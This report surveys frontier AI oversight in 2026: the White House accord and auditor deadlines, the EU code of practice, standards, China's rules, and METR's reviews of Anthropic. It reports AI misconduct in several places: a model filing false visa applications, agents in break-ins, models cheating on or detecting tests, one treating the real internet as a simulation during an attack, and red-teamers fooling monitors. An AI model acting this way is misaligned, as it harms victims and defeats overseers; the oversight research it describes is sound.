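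Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that before its first official meeting the task force told companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. The officials warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility.

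This demand goes beyond California's law, under which a few false visa applications would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident. It is also vague, so a developer whose models cheat on tests every day can't tell which cases are serious enough to report. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is building a reporting system for breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, and it will need clear definitions to be useful.

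The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. According to a White House account, the members discussed no new laws or rules.

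### Dates for the auditors

The accord contained no deadlines. On 3 December, task force officials met the six signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, and the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
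| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

These dates are progress because an outsider can check on 1 January whether a company has announced its plan. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meetings, according to the wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

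The order is also awkward, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need any minimum standards for the auditors to apply. A company might ask its new auditor to help write those standards, and the auditor would then be judging its own work, which is one of the conflicts Desai warns about. Because the standards are "internal", six companies could adopt six different minimums.

Some companies may have little to do by the end of December. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who might count as its external auditor because the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator". For a company with no such arrangement, four weeks is a short time to find a qualified firm, agree on access to sensitive systems and check for conflicts of interest. Such a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract and deciding the scope later.

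Without a new law, the task force could make the January deadline more useful by asking each company to publish its auditor's name, the scope of the audit and the standards the auditor will apply. This information would not help an attacker, and it would let customers and rival companies see who had accepted a serious audit.

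## The European code of practice, international standards and China's commitments

The White House accord lets each company write its own internal standards. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union also has to obey the EU AI Act, whose duties for such models have applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the Act probably covers many of the efficient models that California's law misses.

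In July 2025, the European Commission (the EU's executive) published a code of practice that explains how thorough a test must be and exactly when a report is due, which the Act does not. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, took part, according to Technology's Legal Edge. Two chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

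### What the safety chapter asks for

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) build on the safety frameworks that developers already publish, but ask for more detail. For each main risk, a company is asked to define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and to describe the safeguards each level requires. It is also asked to estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest level reached so far. Unlike a report on a finished model, that forecast could give officials time to prepare.

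Before a release, the company compares the model with these levels and leaves a safety margin, for example in case its tests missed some of what the model can do. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. The company makes this judgement itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, but it must explain its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

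The company must give the office a "model report", without redactions except where national security law requires them. The report explains why the risk is acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. It includes all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. From those examples, an official could notice if the company had recorded a model's refusal to answer a dangerous question as a lack of knowledge.

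The report is due by the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim one. Customers might therefore have a model for three weeks before officials can read the complete case for its safety. This differs from the review before release that OpenAI and Demis Hassabis have proposed.

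Companies must also use independent evaluators before release, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on what "qualified" and "independent" should mean. After release, companies must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. Google's plan for the United States would keep the whole audit report confidential.

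The deadlines for reporting incidents start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

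The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much the five-day rule could matter. Californian officials concluded that their law had not required OpenAI to report it. But Foo (2026) reported that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public knew. OpenAI went public a day after it connected its agents to the attack, so it had told the Commission well within five days. Anthropic took about six days to go public, so whether it met the deadline depends on when it told the Commission.

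The code also divides responsibility for risk inside each company. Officials will presume that a company has met this part of the code only if the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns these rules into a checklist, with separate roles for overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring it and assuring the board that the system works. This separation might have helped at OpenAI, where executives reportedly dismissed safety warnings before the summer's incidents.

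The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

### Who signed, and why some did not

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which means less paperwork and more legal certainty. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, so it does not give the company immunity. However, the Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine.

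A company that does not sign the code has the same legal duties but must show by other means that it meets them, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. It could, for instance, write its own testing method and persuade the AI Office that the method is good enough. It can also sign later, since there is no deadline.

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. No Chinese developer was among them.

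Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, because the code includes measures that the Act does not mention, such as forecasts of future capabilities and surveys of whether staff feel able to raise concerns. But Meta could have rejected those measures and still published its own way of meeting Article 55, so that customers would know how it tests for the risks that the Act covers.

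xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would badly harm innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. This fits with its lawsuit against California's law on disclosing training data. It still has to prove to the Commission that it meets the Act's rules on copyright and transparency.

Some companies that signed in full also had objections. Google's Kent Walker warned that the Act and the code might slow AI in Europe, especially if they departed from existing copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had joined other business leaders that month in asking for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act.

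Walker's worry about approvals is hard to apply to the safety chapter, which does not require companies to wait for permission. Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because an unredacted model report could greatly help a competitor. The Act requires officials to keep such material confidential, but that protection depends on the AI Office's security.

### The Commission's first requests

Until August 2026 the AI Office depended on companies' goodwill. IAPP reported that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to share Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said at the time that, once their new powers began, officials would make sure they got access to Mythos if they needed it.

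Those powers took effect on 2 August. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for testing, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, far above any penalty in California's law. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out how companies must provide access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before any fine.

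The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they stopped people or AI from stealing their models (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request gets a second one, and then risks a fine.

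In October the Commission turned its attention to the summer's break-ins. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the incidents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The case may depend on whether the Act applies, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers say this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority.

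They have a reasonable argument. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as deliberate testing outside a laboratory, and both companies thought their models were in isolated environments. The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires developers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, and that a model attacking a real company is no longer only a test. If any of the models was already on sale in Europe, the exemption would be much harder to claim. The code covers development before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

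If the lawyers are right, the EU has the same gap that OpenAI asked California to close in August. That would be strange, because Europe's deadlines for reporting a breach are stricter than California's.

The Commission was still gathering information in late November. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It had also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

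Staffing may limit what the Commission can do with the answers. Pisonero Hernández reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety, and The Next Web later put the office's enforcement team at 36. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results independently. The Commission already has the legal right to do much of this, so the letter mainly asks for people and equipment.

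### What the simplification changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Critics call this a retreat, and it did delay the rules for many products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants, were postponed from August 2026 to December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices are delayed until August 2028.

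The amendments left the duties for frontier models in place and gave the AI Office some more authority. It alone now supervises most products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and it will receive reports of serious incidents involving them. The amendments also clarify its powers to inspect companies remotely and on site. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including general image tools that lack reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers evidently had in mind tools like Grok's image editor, which caused a scandal in January.

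The high-risk rules were delayed partly because technical standards were not ready. Cooley notes that companies therefore could not be sure how to show that their systems complied with the law.

### How a standard gets its force

A technical standard is a document that describes an agreed way of doing something, such as wiring a plug or managing a risk. For the AI Act, the process has five main steps:

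1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard on a particular requirement.
2. National bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, send experts to a joint committee, JTC 21, which writes a draft.
3. The public and the national bodies comment on the draft.
4. The national bodies vote.
5. The Commission checks the text and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

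After the last step, regulators must presume that a company following the standard complies with the matching part of the law. A company that uses another method must prove that the method works. Most companies will prefer the standard, so the people who write it have a great deal of influence.

The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, did not reach public comment until that October. Committees that work by consensus are slow, and this one had to turn broad legal phrases about accuracy or human oversight into criteria that an inspector could check. The Omnibus now requires the Commission to ask for standards that satisfy both the AI Act and existing product laws, so manufacturers should not have to follow two sets.

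These standards are for high-risk systems. There is no European standard for frontier models yet, and until there is, the Act lets developers rely on the code of practice. Whoever writes that standard will therefore decide how much of the code to keep. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reported that leading companies were pushing for industry-led safety standards, with Google DeepMind and Anthropic arguing for them.

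Standards also affect market access outside Europe. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, and Google wants countries to recognise each other's AI assessments. A bank or a ministry can also refuse to buy from a supplier that has no certificate, even if the law doesn't require one.

Standards also affect liability. A revised EU directive covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, a court can presume that a product was defective if it broke mandatory safety rules. Evidence that the maker followed a recognised standard would help the maker resist that claim. Texas gives a defence to some companies that find a violation themselves and substantially follow guidance from NIST, the US standards agency.

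Following an industry's usual practice does not always protect a company from liability. In 1932 a US appeals court ruled on a case in which two tugboats had lost barges full of coal in a storm. The tugs had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An American court could likewise hold an AI developer liable even if the developer had met a lenient standard written by its competitors.

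### Management standards and tests of models

ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, is the best-known AI standard that a company can be certified for. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct its mistakes. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the auditing firm Schellman had certified it as meeting the standard.

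To certify a company, an auditor reviews the procedures in its management system but does not have to find out whether a model can help someone make a virus. The standard is still useful, especially for a business with no process, but customers should not treat the certificate as an assessment of a model.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, has a similar limit. It organises the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk but sets no pass mark. NIST has since drafted guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, which is closer to what testers of frontier models need.

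The Frontier Model Forum directly addresses the most dangerous capabilities of AI models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes shared practices for safety frameworks and for testing models' biological and cyber abilities, and in 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities and threats. It moves faster than a standards committee because only its members need to agree, but its papers have less authority for the same reason. The member companies fund and govern it, and it has no power to inspect or fine them.

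### Do the companies write their own rules?

Critics say companies have too much influence over standards, and not only at the Forum. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found in early 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. National bodies nominate the experts, but taking part means paying for years of meetings, which a large company can afford much more easily than a charity or a university department.

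The companies reply that they have the expertise. Few people outside the developers have trained a frontier model or watched one try to deceive its monitors, and a standard written by people who had never done so might require tests that measure nothing. That is true, and it is a good reason for the companies' engineers to help write the standards. But it does not follow that they should decide how much risk is acceptable, because people who live near a potential target of an attack or work in a hospital have just as much right to an opinion on that.

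The European code shows that developers can comment on rules without writing them. Academics and other independent experts wrote the drafts, and developers commented on them. The code includes provisions that a committee of developers would probably not have volunteered, such as access to models with few safeguards and a limit on delaying bad news. The EU also has an Advisory Forum of 174 members from universities, civil society and industry, which can only advise on standards, according to Agence Europe. Its members elected one chair from a civil society group and another from a small Portuguese AI company.

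### China's promises and its tests

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed AI Safety Commitments organised by the government-backed AI Industry Alliance of China. The companies promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can and cannot do, and support research on the safety of advanced systems.

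Much of the Chinese text resembles what American companies promised the White House in 2023. Unlike the Seoul commitments, which Zhipu also signed, it has no risk thresholds and no promise to stop developing or deploying a model if its risks are too high. No outside auditor checks whether the signatories keep their promises.

China's binding rules are stricter than its companies' promises, but they mostly address different dangers. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the regulator must accept a chatbot before its public launch. The United States has no such general requirement.

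The Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service, a technical document from February 2024, explains what to test. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It draws at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In two further tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Without the 5% limit, a company could pass by making the model refuse nearly everything.

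Neither the European code nor any American law provides numbers this clear. But a service could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass the first test. That might be tolerable for rude remarks, but it would be far too many for working instructions for a nerve agent. The document tells developers to pay attention to models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help to make malware and biological weapons, but it sets no test for any of these.

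The 2023 measures also exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public in China. A laboratory could use a powerful model internally, or publish its weights for foreign users, without going through the assessment for that use. The EU's law may therefore be more demanding for the strongest Chinese models, which people around the world can download. It applies to models on the European market wherever their developers are based, and it does not exempt open-weight models from its duties on systemic risk. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the Commission sent its first information requests to companies in Asia as well as in Europe and the United States.

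## What outside reviewers have been able to check

METR, the nonprofit that has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, can enter a company only by invitation. Unlike the European Commission, it can't demand documents from a developer or fine it for refusing. Even so, its work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is probably the most detailed public check of a frontier developer so far. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which is one of the four risks in the company's proposal to Congress.

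### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and reports that they interviewed roughly 15 employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

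Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and let METR question the researchers who understood them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR also saw employee surveys and data on computing power and staffing. This was more access than METR had expected. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

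The dates on which each model became available to most employees turned out to be very useful, because they let METR put released and unreleased models on one timeline. A model can help build its successor for months before customers get it, and some models are never released.

### How METR reached its estimate

Anthropic has its own version of an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that these scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

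METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that figure, but the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. A bigger problem is that the size of a point on the index depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the later increase. However, the scores of newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump.

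The benchmarks alone are therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's final judgement also drew on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The estimate covers tasks with answers that a tester can grade, and it may not apply to other skills, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

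METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

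In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were right, the company's models would not improve 12 times as fast, because an experiment that takes an hour to write may still wait days for computers and then produce no useful result.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used published figures to estimate how much coding agents increase researchers' output. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the condition about code quality and concision is a strong assumption when a model writes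 most of the code.

### Was the August report too reassuring?

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

METR read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also considered a figure above two plausible. Using the private figures, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

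The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's answer could be consistent with METR's figures. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. AI would then be making its research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). If progress had tripled, the same calculation would give about 2.1. These rough calculations show that the speedup could be above or below the warning threshold. Anthropic knew this in August and should have told the public, since a warning threshold is of little use if the company reports a near miss as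 a clear negative.

METR (2026) had found a different weakness in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. It agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It then published its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

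That review came out in May, and METR's review of the August report came out 83 days after the report. By then the July models were nearly four months old, and Anthropic released its next system card four days later. An outside review this slow comes too late to affect decisions about the models it covers, though it can improve the next report.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's publications. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything that mattered to them. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

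METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, reports that McCandlish admitted the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

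This is a better reason than most companies have for secrecy, because a faster race would worsen the danger METR was studying. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Leaks from outside reviewers are a real risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, then probed its systems in May and failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

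Anthropic could let a second evaluator, or the government's testers at CAISI, read the unredacted assessment and publish whether they agreed with it. It could also promise to release the evidence after about a year, so that other researchers could check whether METR had been right. By then, rivals would probably have found many of the same methods.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amendment to the company's share prospectus. An earlier amendment had said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

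The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic deserves some credit for using a forecast, because waiting for proof would delay the warning.

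The decision did not commit Anthropic to slowing down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original prospectus as a promise to accept embedded evaluators whether or not competitors did, but to slow down only if they did too. He also notes that it presents AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan, and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without such AI.

Anthropic itself judged whether it had reached a safety threshold. It was approaching that threshold and a commercial goal at the same time, which is a strong reason for someone else to make the judgment.

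### How much access the other developers have given

No other developer has published a comparable outside study of how much AI is speeding up its research. METR's work elsewhere has mostly covered new models and the systems companies use to monitor their agents.

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside the companies might escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the removals it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This suggests that a useful review doesn't always require heavy redaction, although a study of monitoring probably reveals less than other reviews would about how to train a better model.

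A METR researcher also spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past its monitors as a misbehaving model might, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But according to METR (2026), the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models do much of their planning in text that monitors can read, so METR concluded that they would find the same attack very hard. This conclusion depends on models continuing to plan in readable text.

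OpenAI allowed a similar exercise in the autumn. METR's *Updates* records that one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitors and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also tested OpenAI's models before release, and published its summary for GPT-5.6 Sol on the day of the model's limited launch.

| Developer | What METR has examined | Conditions and limits |
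|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The pace of research, risk reports, monitoring of agents, new models | Could decline requests and redact non-public information |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of agents, new models, how its agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in | The review of the break-in excluded the company's own handling of it |
| Google and Meta | Risks from internal agents, in the joint pilot | Neither has a review of its own on METR's list |
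| xAI | None listed | xAI is not among the partners METR names |

The companies differ less on payment. METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and free use of models. It can operate without charging fees because donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly audit of every large developer, which would probably need steadier funding than donations.

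### Can a guest be a check?

In October Anthropic began carrying out Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the authority to require redactions of some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

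*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants would normally have to withdraw from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people being audited.

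The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is serious, but METR's conduct in November counts against it. METR said publicly that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold the company said it had not reached, and it drew attention to the redactions. A reviewer under Anthropic's influence would probably have done neither. Accountants' disclosure rules would still be worth copying, because readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

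Gyges is right about authority. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in 2025, it acknowledged that its own practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. Reviewers can examine a company fairly thoroughly if it cooperates, but they may not be able to examine it at all if it refuses. Only a law can change that, and the FRONTIER Act would do so by making licensed assessments compulsory for the largest developers.

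### How much assurance is enough?

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that differ in how long an audit takes and how much the auditor sees. Several of the group work at AVERI, which Brundage launched in January 2026.

At the lowest level, auditors spend weeks on particular systems and rely largely on what the company gives them. The next level takes months and also covers the organisation itself, using internal documents and staff interviews. The upper levels require years of nearly complete access, and Fortune (2026) reports that the highest is meant to be good enough for an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

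By that standard, METR's autumn assessment was close to the second level on one subject. It lasted 11 weeks and used interviews and internal data. But METR chose a narrow question and would have struggled to detect whether a company had withheld an inconvenient file. No comparable assessment exists for the security of Anthropic's model weights, or for most risks at the other developers.

The levels could make audits much easier to compare. Under the White House accord, for example, each company will soon announce an outside auditor, but an audit could mean two weeks with selected documents or a year inside the company. If each company also had to state the level of its audit, customers could tell which kind it was. AVERI would gain influence from such a rule, but it could publish the criteria and let other auditors apply them.

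### Grades, late reports and missing ones

Researchers without access can still compare what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, does this in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, it collected public evidence and companies' survey answers on 35 indicators, in areas such as risk assessment, current harms, governance and information sharing. A panel of eight outside experts then graded the companies.

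| Developer | Overall grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Meta, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than today's. The index is useful because it covers xAI and the Chinese developers, which METR has not reviewed. But it rewards disclosure as well as safety, so a company that kept good safeguards private would score badly, and one with a well-written policy might do well even if its monitoring system was poor. Much has also happened since these grades, including the break-ins of summer 2026.

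Some documents that such an index depends on have been published late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, calling it an experimental release, and published its model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises, and Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. The reply was weak, because calling a model experimental does not make it less dangerous when anyone can use it.

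OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. That reason is stronger if the model was no more capable than its predecessors, but only OpenAI judged whether that was true. xAI's delays with Grok 4 and its safety framework were longer. California now requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, so future disputes will probably be about which models count as frontier models.

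Reports published promptly can also miss problems. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some traffic had not passed through the filters meant to catch requests about chemical and biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap lasted 11 months, and Anthropic had published a risk report in February without noticing it. The company then had a model search the stored conversations, checked 62 suspicious ones by hand and found none that gave an attacker usable help.

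Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first sceptical of these reports but now finds them valuable, because Anthropic admitted to mistakes it did not have to reveal. He adds the condition that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst ones. Only someone with access to its records could check this.

### When a model recognises the test

Access does not help reviewers much if the tests are misleading. Once models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, it stops being informative, because a model that scores 97% could be slightly better than the last one or far better. Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have reached this point. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe this as a wider problem and find that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

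Models can also behave differently when they think someone is testing them. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. METR's *Notes* report that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. A model that behaves well in an obvious trap may do so because it has noticed the trap. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real environment for a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it convinced itself that the real internet was a simulation and carried on with an attack.

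Testers can make their environments more realistic, for instance by copying tasks from the company's work. They can also read the model's reasoning. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review that reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in the results, so that confidence rested partly on information from the company under review.

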